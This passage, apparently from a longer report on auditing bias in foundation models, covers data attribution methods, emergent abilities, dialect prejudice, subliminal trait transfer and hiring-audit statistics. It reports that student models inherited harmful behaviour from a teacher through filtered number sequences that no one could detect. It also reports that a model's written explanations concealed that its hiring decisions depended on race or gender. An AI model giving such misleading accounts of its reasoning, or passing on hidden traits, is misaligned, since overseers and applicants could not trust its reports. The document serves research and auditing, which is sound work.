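Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar, their gradient-based method, with BM25, a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words. They used a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 160 billion tokens. For each of 5,415 facts, such as the country in which a college is located, they retrieved the ten passages that each method ranked highest. They then checked whether the passages stated the fact and measured how much one further training step on a passage raised the probability of the right answer.

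| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar found passages that had more effect on the model. Keyword search's errors don't fully explain this difference, because in a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

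In one example relevant to bias, the model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye had died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top-ranked passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may be guessing from statistical associations, such as those between names and nationalities. An auditor searching for statements about Shumye would not have found the passage about the professor.

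The 2024 study also found that influential passages contain the fact more often as models grow and train for longer. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a later study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where supporting documents were still among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions identify the right training data when those data are already known. They trained one small model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had a certain property, then kept the test cases that only the first model got right. For these cases, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences were among those removed. The share reached 86% for one grammatical pattern, phrases such as "there are few cars". It was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", although keyword search found them perfectly.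 For facts, it reached 35% on one corpus and 26% on the other. They warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame".

An attribution method may be right to select a document that doesn't contain the property being traced. Dai and colleagues set aside the sentences that directly contained a grammatical pattern and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of their corpus. Retraining without these 60,000 sentences lowered accuracy by a median of 12 percentage points more than retraining without a similar random set. Nobody has yet tested stereotypes in this way, but if they work like grammar, some of the documents that support a stereotype will not mention it, and an auditor could not tell those documents from attribution errors by reading them.

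Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They train one copy of the model towards its own output and another away from it, then look for the training passages on which the two copies differ most. On a model trained on Wikipedia, a training step on the method's top ten passages changed the output's probability by 78%, compared with 57% for keyword search and 9% for TrackStar, which did about the same as random passages. On this kind of test in 2024, TrackStar had done much better than keyword search. Berdoz and colleagues used a tiny model and left out one of TrackStar's adjustments, but the best method evidently depends on the model and the task.

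### Whether the methods agree

An auditor could be more confident in the result if different methods identified the same documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings and shared words. They trained seven models on each of five tasks and used every method to score 1,000 random training documents.

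Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and those from gradients and text embeddings were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth also tried an easier test, using one method's scores to predict which of two documents another would rank higher, where chance accuracy was 50%. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when methods based on shared words were paired with those based on embeddings.

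Two closely related methods, plain gradient similarity and influence functions with an inverse Hessian, gave almost uncorrelated rankings, although one predicted the other well in the pairwise test. That test fits a separate prediction for each output, so it would count a perfectly reversed ranking as predictable. An auditor who needs to know whether a document supports or counteracts a bias therefore can't rely on agreement measured this way.

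Most of 1,000 random documents have little to do with any one output, so some of the disagreement may concern documents that hardly matter. Agreement would not prove accuracy, since related methods can share an error. Still, Schoenegger and Roth point out that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A provider might pick one that attributes a biased output to a public web archive rather than to its own paid annotators. Auditors should therefore name the method before anyone sees the results.

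### A stereotype with no single source

A ranked list of influential documents works best when a few of them account for most of an output, as when a model repeats a rare fact. It is less useful for stereotypes, which many documents contribute to. Suppose two million documents contribute to the link between a nationality and dishonesty. If each of the top ten had 100 times the average influence, together they would account for 0.05% of the total. Removing them would have almost no effect on the bias, and calling them its source would be misleading.

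Estimating how much a whole group of documents contributes, such as everything from one forum, is more useful than estimating the effect of a single document. The usual method adds up the scores of the individual documents. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that these sums ranked groups nearly correctly, with rank correlations of 0.8 to 1.0 between predicted and actual effects. However, the sums tended to underestimate the effects and could be far off.

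One reason is that a sum ignores overlap between documents. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction of ½ δᵀ H_f δ, where δ is the total movement of the parameters after removing the group and H_f is the curvature of f. In the two-parameter example, 100 near-copies of document B would have a summed effect of 100 × −0.0065 = −0.65. Removing them would move the parameters by δ = (−0.025, −0.6). If f has a curvature of 1 in each parameter, the correction is +0.18 and the estimate shrinks to −0.47. The correction grows with the square of the group's size, so for a single copy it is only 0.00002. A positive correction makes a predicted fall smaller and a predicted rise larger, so a simple sum can overestimate or underestimate the effect.

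On six combinations of datasets and fairly small models, the corrected estimate followed the results of retraining much better than the sum did. Nobody has shown that it works for millions of web pages used to train a large language model.

Nadkarni and colleagues edited a group of training documents to test its effect on gender bias. They gave OLMo 2 models sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person the pronoun referred to. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit a gender stereotype and sentences that go against it. In one stretch of the training data, they found every document that mentioned a profession for which the model showed bias, and replaced the stereotypical pronouns with those of the opposite gender. They then repeated that stretch of training.

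The bias fell in both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female. This is direct evidence that those documents contributed to the bias. But some bias remained. The experiment also covered only a short, early part of training, so the improvement might not have lasted.

Their parallel experiment on facts suggests how widely the relevant evidence can be spread. Replacing the documents that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", reduced learning but left accuracy at least 30 points above a simple baseline. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either part, 17% to 44% of the data. Removing all support for a stereotype might likewise mean removing most mentions of the group, which would leave the model with very little information about it.

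### Testing a source or a fine-tuning set

Attribution can still help an auditor decide what to test. If the most influential documents for a biased output come disproportionately from one forum, the auditor has a reason to examine that forum's documents as a group. Retraining from a saved checkpoint, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, takes much less compute than retraining from scratch. It requires the checkpoint, the data and the order in which the model saw them, which few developers release. For a closed model, only the provider can do this, although an auditor could specify the test and ask for the results.

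Fine-tuning sets are much more manageable because they are small. *f-INE* (2025), which proposes a way to estimate influence despite the randomness of training, uses a planted bias as a test case. It adds 50 slanted examples about each of several subjects to a clean instruction set, and a model trained on the combined set writes negatively about those subjects. The slant is easy to overlook. One example lists two diplomatic initiatives by Joe Biden, then adds that critics think they may be more about optics than change. An auditor skimming the set might mistake that for balance, but retraining without the 50 examples about him would reveal their combined effect.

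A deployer can run this kind of test on its own data even if the provider's corpus is secret, as long as it can fine-tune the model. Suppose the bank has fine-tuned a model on 5,000 old loan summaries, and the model now calls applicants from group B "unreliable" in 9% of summaries, against 4% for group A. The auditor suspects that the 400 summaries from one branch contribute to this gap, and fine-tunes the original model again without them, using five random seeds. As a control, the auditor repeats the process but removes 400 random summaries from other branches instead.

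If the average gap falls from 5 points to 2 without the branch's summaries but is still 4.8 in the control, those summaries account for most of the gap. If both versions stay near 5 points, the auditor can fine-tune without any of the bank's summaries, or test the original model directly. A gap that persists in either test must come from the provider's model or from the bank's instructions to it.

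## Abilities and preferences that inspecting the data does not predict

An auditor who searches a corpus for stereotypes, or retrains a model without one branch's loan summaries, has to suspect a particular cause of bias first. But foundation models can develop abilities that nobody thought to look for, including some that let them treat groups differently. They can also pick up preferences from data that has no visible connection to those preferences.

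### Abilities that appear in larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. As model size increases, test scores stay near chance and then climb steeply. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters.

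Experts have also misjudged what larger models could do. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which was about three times as large, later passed the test without the changes they had proposed.

Wei and colleagues point out that developers do not explicitly include such tasks in pretraining, and that probably nobody knows the full range of tasks a model can do. The loan classifier could use only its five columns, but a complete list of a foundation model's training data would not show everything the model can infer from an application.

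### How a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

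| Accuracy per token | Share of answers entirely correct | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Accuracy per token rises by less than a fifth from the top row to the bottom, but the share of correct answers rises more than fivefold. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 would get about one answer in a thousand right, so it would probably score zero on a 100-question test.

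Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict scoring but added more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two metrics that give no credit for a near miss, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

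Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual progress look sudden. They thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading also has a sharp threshold. When they scored one model family, LaMDA, on the probabilities it gave to each option, the jumps disappeared.

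### Jumps that remain

Later work has found jumps in performance that persist when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two exam-style benchmarks, using both the probability they assigned to the right answer and the measure that had smoothed out LaMDA's results. On both measures, performance rose sharply only after the model's pretraining error had fallen below a certain level.

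Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked individual abilities through training in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct number stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between consecutive checkpoints. The timing varied with the seed, and some of the smallest models never learned the task.

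The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the words before it. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns into the checkpoint from just before the jump, the ability appeared early. This is good evidence of a real change inside the model. However, the models were tiny compared with commercial ones, and the tasks were much simpler than judging a loan application.

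*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

The dispute affects how much warning an auditor gets. If an ability grows smoothly, the auditor could in principle predict it by measuring smaller versions of the model with a sensitive metric, but only if they thought to test for it. If the ability appears abruptly, at a point that depends on the random seed, testing smaller versions may give no warning.

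Applicants could see a sudden change in either case, because a bank acts on the model's whole answers. For example, once a model can infer an applicant's race from the name of a college, it can treat applicants differently by race even though the application does not mention race.

### Dialect as a route to unequal treatment

Over 30 million people speak African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models judge people for using AAE. Its method comes from the matched guise technique in sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers.

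The researchers used 2,019 tweets in AAE with translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to adjectives. The prompts never mentioned race. Tests on unpaired tweets gave consistent results.

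The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other older models linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". Across the models, the associations with the dialect most resembled the stereotypes of African Americans that people in the US reported in a 1933 study. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans directly, the strongest associations were all positive.

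Hofmann and colleagues then asked models for verdicts in imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with AAE texts and 22.8% with standard English texts. These results show that dialect alone can change a model's decision, though they do not predict real verdicts, since no court decides a case on a single tweet. The ratio of the acquittal rates, 31.3% to 37.9%, is 0.83, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

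Larger models processed AAE better and showed more prejudice against its speakers, but less open prejudice against African Americans. This shows that a bias can grow along with a useful ability. It is not emergence in Wei's strict sense, because the smaller models already showed some prejudice against AAE speakers.

Post-training did not solve the problem either. GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback, unlike its predecessor GPT-3. On a scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives that the models linked with African Americans had an average favourability of 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5. For speakers of African American English, the averages were −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, and the difference was not statistically significant.

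Hofmann and colleagues think the prejudice comes from web text, which includes parodies of AAE. They suggest that developers already filter out open racism because they recognise it, but do nothing similar about dialect prejudice. The corpus methods described earlier could easily miss this prejudice too. An auditor who calculated the PMI between group names and negative adjectives would learn nothing about sentences that never name a group.

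### Dialect prejudice in newer models

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, repeated the test on 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts, such as whether the person was hireable. One experiment changed only the name in a biography, and the other used the same texts in standard English and African American English.

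The two experiments gave opposite results on hiring. African American English lowered the share of "hireable" answers in all 19 models, by 30.5 percentage points on average. Names typical of Black people raised the share in all 19, by 3.1 points on average. An auditor who varied only the names would have concluded that the models slightly favoured Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the kind of discrimination that outsiders test for most often.

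The dialect result on hiring comes from only 15 pairs of texts, which Törnberg made by systematically adding features of AAE, so the size of the gap might differ for text that people wrote naturally. The agreement among 19 models from nine organisations is more convincing than the size of the gap.

How a deployer uses a model can increase its bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They used the same 2,019 pairs as Hofmann and colleagues, and showed the two dialect versions of each tweet either separately or together. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference in ratings between dialects was on average 52% larger when the model saw both versions together. This may be partly because the two texts differed only in dialect, whereas real applications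 differ in many ways. Even so, a bank that asks a model to rank applicants should test it on rankings as well as on single applications.

Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect in the prompt often made the bias worse, which they say contradicts Hofmann and colleagues. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025), ten models tended to recommend dialect writers for jobs such as farm work and writers of standard German for jobs such as psychiatry, and this bias was also stronger when the prompt named the dialect.

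The contradiction may be smaller than it looks, because Hofmann and colleagues named a race, while both later studies named a dialect. Developers could have trained their models not to disparage African Americans without doing anything similar for speakers of AAE or Bavarian.

*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested whether models link Straattaal, a Dutch urban youth variety, with names common among people with a migration background. All the models did, and larger and newer ones such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so most strongly. The study counts this as stereotyping, but some of it may be accurate knowledge of who uses Straattaal. The result shows that these models can infer a group from a way of writing, which would allow unequal treatment but does not prove that it occurs.

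Dialect can also affect routine tasks that don't seem to involve judging people. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on labeling tweets as positive, negative or neutral. For 15% to 53% of tweets, depending on the model, the label changed between the African American English (AAE) version and its translation. Gemma 3 had the lowest share, and poor translations explain little of it. The share was still 13% when the researchers kept only cases in which translating the tweet back into AAE left the label unchanged and native speakers judged the result natural. A bank that used such a model to find angry complaints could misread some customers more often than others.

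### A preference passed on through numbers

Dialect prejudice at least has a plausible source in text that people can read. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, describe preferences that pass from one model to another through data in which readers find no trace of them. *Nature* published the research in April 2026. The main experiment had five steps:

1. Take a language model and instruct it to love owls. This is the teacher.
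2. Have the teacher write sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. Discard any output that does not fit a strict numerical format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences. This is the student, which never receives the instruction about owls.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal, in many different ways.

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that student models trained on numbers from a teacher model named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code. In another experiment, students of a teacher that gave harmful answers began to give them too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

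The filter might have missed hidden references to owls, so Cloud and colleagues looked for them. They read many of the examples and asked language models to detect the trait, but neither method worked reliably. They then trained two students on numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano. The numbers changed the preferences of the student based on GPT-4.1 nano, but not those of the student based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers contained a code that meant "owl", other models should have been able to learn it. The result suggests that the signal depends on the parameters of a particular model.

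Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a teacher and a student start with the same parameters, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about.

A hypothetical model with two parameters, a and b, shows how training on a number can change an unrelated preference. The model's preference for owls is a + 2b, and the number it writes in reply to a certain prompt is 3a + b. Turning the original model into a teacher raises a by 0.2 and b by 0.4, which increases both the preference and the number by 1. The student starts from the original parameters and trains on the teacher's number. Training changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the number, so a rises by 0.15 and b by 0.05. This moves the student's number halfway to the teacher's and also raises its preference for owls by 0.25. In a different model,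 the preference might be 2b − a, and the same training step would lower it by 0.05.

The theorem does not give the size of the effect, and it covers only a single small step, while fine-tuning takes many. According to Nature Asia, the mechanism in large language models is still unclear.

### Paraphrases that contradict the preference

Many companies train assistants on text that another model has written or rephrased, while few train them on lists of random numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether a preference can pass from one model to another through ordinary sentences. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it repeatedly paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1.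 They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

The new students named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often and eagles 11.1 points more often than students trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher. The effects for elephants and wolves were below 3 points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

In a second test, the sentences insulted the animal the teacher was supposed to love, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. Students still named dolphins 18.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. Softened insults probably do not explain this, because a check found them in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases. However, no human raters checked the paraphrases systematically, so small differences in meaning could remain. An auditor who relied on word associations in this training set would have predicted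 the opposite.

### Preferences and social bias

These experiments mostly involve simple preferences. Cloud and colleagues tested favourite animals and trees as well as harmful behaviour, and Gisler and colleagues tested only animals. Neither group tested whether a student inherits a lower opinion of people from one nationality or speakers of one dialect. The transfer of harmful behaviour, a broader trait than liking owls, makes this plausible but is not evidence that social bias transfers in the same way.

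*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers observe subliminal learning most consistently when the teacher and student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has since found it in models that process images as well as text.

In practice, the model that generates training data and the model trained on it share a base often enough to matter. Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train on synthetic data, and may well generate it with an earlier version of the model they are training. A bank could do the same if it had a model write example loan summaries and then fine-tuned a copy of that model on them.

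### Checking the source and predicting the result

Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where synthetic data came from and testing the model that generated them. The record would need to include the instructions given to the model as well as its name. In their experiment, the preference came entirely from an instruction, so an auditor who tested GPT-4.1 nano without that instruction would have found nothing unusual. The auditor would also need to know which biases to test for.

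In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to predict how a dataset would affect a model before anyone trains the model on it. They run the untrained model on the examples and average its internal activity. They then add a multiple of that average to the model's activity while it answers test questions, such as what its favourite animal is. They use the answers to predict what the model would say after training.

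The researchers tested this on four datasets that seemed unrelated to the preferences they were designed to create. The table gives the percentage of answers from one model, Qwen3-14B, that named the target.

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

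The method's forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. It predicted an increase for Reagan but missed most of it, and it predicted a rise for New York City when the share collapsed. Keyword searches and GPT-4o's judgments of the data detected nothing in any of the four sets.

The method takes about 20% of the computing time of fine-tuning, but it requires access to the model's internal activity, which most commercial providers do not give. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of multiples and kept the best result. An auditor who did not know the outcome in advance might choose a worse multiple. The researchers call these preferences biases, but none of the four concerns the treatment of a social group. An auditor with enough access could use the forecasts to decide which datasets to investigate first, but a modest forecast can precede a very large change, as it did for Reagan.

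## Testing a model's outputs before release

Corpus searches, attribution and forecasts all rely on training data or a model's internal activity, which the bank's auditor usually cannot see. An output test requires only *black-box access*, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. The auditor can submit two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the model keeps recommending one and refusing the other, the name must have caused the difference, whatever the corpus contained. However, the test does not show which documents or which stage of training produced the bias, so it gives the provider little help in fixing it.

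### Building a correspondence experiment

Economists developed correspondence experiments to study human employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar experiment on 14 language models. An employer who received the same résumé under two names might become suspicious, but a model doesn't retain earlier requests, so an auditor can change only the name.

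Each case in the experiment combines a real job posting with an invented candidate. The experiment used about 6,000 entry-level postings with four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair have the same education, work history, age and gender. The prompt tells the model to act as a hiring manager and to answer only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

The name has to signal a group clearly. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), another hiring study, uses 320 first names. In voter and mortgage records, at least 90% of the people with each name belong to the group it represents. Names also carry information about education, income and citizenship, so a gap in outputs between names does not reflect race alone.

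In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) combined names with pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words, then checked whether four models could identify the intended group. The models almost always identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the Native American ones. If an auditor found no gap for Native American applicants, the model might have failed to recognize them as Native American.

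A model can also give different answers to the same request, because it usually chooses each word partly at random. An auditor can repeat each request and record the share of approvals, or switch the randomness off, as Gao and colleagues did, so that the model always gives its most probable answer. Switching it off requires fewer runs but gives a cruder measure. If changing the name in a request lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 60%, the answer stays the same, but a drop from 51% to 49% turns an approval into a refusal.

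The usual measure of the effect is the demographic parity gap. With paired candidates, only pairs in which the two candidates get different answers contribute to it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the white candidate alone got a "yes" in 953 pairs and the Black candidate alone in 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test compares this split with what a fair coin would produce. If a coin toss decided each of these 1,396 pairs, the white candidate would normally get the only "yes" in about 660 to 735 of them, so chance is a very poor explanation for 953.

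### Counting names instead of calls

A large number of calls can make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose an auditor chooses ten names for each group and makes 10,000 calls with each name. The model approves about half of the applications, and the gap between the groups is 1 percentage point. The standard error measures how much that gap would vary by chance. If all 200,000 calls were independent, it would be 0.22 points, and the gap would be highly significant.

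But a model may respond differently to names within the same group. If approval rates for those names have a standard deviation of 4 points, then with 10 names per group, the choice of names alone gives the gap a standard error of 4 × √(2/10), or 1.8 points. A 1-point gap could easily result from the particular names the auditor picked, and more calls with the same names would not reduce that error. Spreading the same number of calls over 400 names per group, with 250 calls per name, would reduce the gap's standard error to about 0.36 points.

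Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 full names per group, each on at most 12 résumés. Gao and colleagues accounted for the similarity between the four pairs that share a job posting, but not for the reuse of names from fixed lists, so their margins of error may be somewhat too narrow.

### How many cases an audit needs

An auditor should decide in advance how small a gap the test must be able to detect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the chosen size (the power). If the two groups consist of separate, independent cases, the number needed in each group is:

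n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the power. The loan classifier's rates of 50% and 38% require 7.85 × 0.4856 / 0.0144, or about 265 cases per group. To detect a difference between 50% and 48%, the auditor would need 7.85 × 0.4996 / 0.0004, or about 9,800 per group.

Pairing can considerably reduce the sample size needed. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers in only 5.8% of pairs, and at that rate about 1,100 pairs would detect a 2-point gap. Testing a model whose answers change more often would require more pairs.

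The number of test cases grows quickly for a general-purpose model. Suppose an auditor wants to test 12 groups (two genders in each of six ethnic groups) on 20 tasks in 10 languages, with 9,800 cases for each combination. That comes to 23.5 million cases, and testing a second wording of every prompt would double the number. The plan would still leave out age, disability and dialect, and 20 tasks are a tiny fraction of what people do with such a model. More computing power would not let the auditor test every task, because nobody has a complete list of them.

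More comparisons also produce more false alarms. If the auditor compared 11 groups with a twelfth in all 200 combinations of task and language, about 110 of the 2,200 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level even if the model had no bias. The Bonferroni correction prevents most of these false alarms by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons, but the stricter threshold requires larger samples. When Gao and colleagues corrected for testing 14 models, the racial gaps for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were no longer significant.

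### Gaps that appear in realistic prompts

An auditor can test only some prompts, so it matters whether a result for one prompt holds for others. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that it often does not. They gave models résumés from the IT sector, varied the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. In a simple version of the task, like those in earlier research, the instructions kept racial and gender gaps close to zero.

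The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models for a short explanation before the answer removed the gap, but the gap returned when the models were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the experiments, differences in interview rates reached 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

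Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's references to diversity were responsible, but the gaps were about the same size after they deleted those passages. Part of the explanation may be that the simple task was too easy to pass. Gemma 2 27B accepted 95% of candidates in the simple version and 80% in the realistic one, while Mistral's rate fell from 87% to 40%. If a model accepts 95% of candidates overall from two equally large groups, the gap between the groups cannot exceed 10 points, and a small preference may never change a decision. An auditor should therefore test a model at roughly the acceptance rate it will have in use.

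The bias persisted when names were removed. In another experiment, the résumés were anonymous except for a line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. Models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The colleges also differ in prestige and region, so race might not explain the whole gap. But editing the model's internal representation of race sharply reduced the gap, which is the researchers' best evidence that race was largely responsible.

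The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 points more often, and its decision on 63 résumés depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender. None of its explanations mentioned race or gender. For example, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" because her government experience was transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, so a reviewer would have to see both to notice the contradiction, but a real applicant's file contains only one.

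These experiments are a limited guide to actual hiring because the prompts had no detailed job descriptions and the résumés came from a single field. The experiments show that a good result on a simple prompt is weak evidence about a longer one, but not how large a gap a particular employer should expect between the two.

### Different tasks, different biases

Recent models often show gaps in this direction, at least for interviews. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured white candidates. Of the 13 newer models, seven significantly favoured Black candidates even after the Bonferroni correction, by up to 3.01 points. Most newer models also favoured women. A result from 2023 would have misled anyone who applied it to a later model, which is one reason to repeat audits over time.

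Keita and colleagues made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate each candidate's salary while playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The male versions received higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

Some of that gap came from the wording, because the male versions used words such as "decisive" and the female versions used words such as "empathetic". In a smaller test with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they took the recruiter's role, but in only one when they took the expert's. Neither study measured both interviews and salaries for the same candidates, but an employer that tested only who gets an interview could conclude that its model favours women and miss a pay gap that favours men.

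Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) looked for such differences on a much larger scale in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They tested 16 open models on politicians, countries and companies, in English, Russian and Chinese, and collected about 1.9 billion data points. They wrote sentences with a blank for the name, each containing enough evidence to determine the right answer. One describes a country that could not support its funding claims when partners asked for proof, so the model should label the country "not credible" whether it is Sweden or Algeria.

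The researchers scored how favourably a model labelled each name compared with the average name in the same sentence. Zero is average, and a positive score is favourable. Some scores changed sign from one task to another:

| Subject | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | +0.149 (average of three tasks) | −0.427 (breaches of international law) |
| Financial companies | +0.103 (quality of products and services) | −0.139 (regulatory violations) |
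| Agricultural companies | +0.101 (regulatory violations) | −0.079 (quality of products and services) |

Averaging over all the tasks would partly cancel out these differences. Other patterns were more stable. Western countries scored higher than countries in the Global South, and changing the language or wording of the prompt affected the size of the biases more than their direction.

The scores do not show how many answers were wrong. Elbouanani and colleagues divided each difference by the spread across names, so a model that treated all countries almost identically could still have some high and low scores. They also left out closed models such as GPT and Gemini because so many tests would have cost too much. The invented sentences seem to be a reasonable substitute for real ones, since their scores correlated strongly with scores from news articles, tweets and other existing text.

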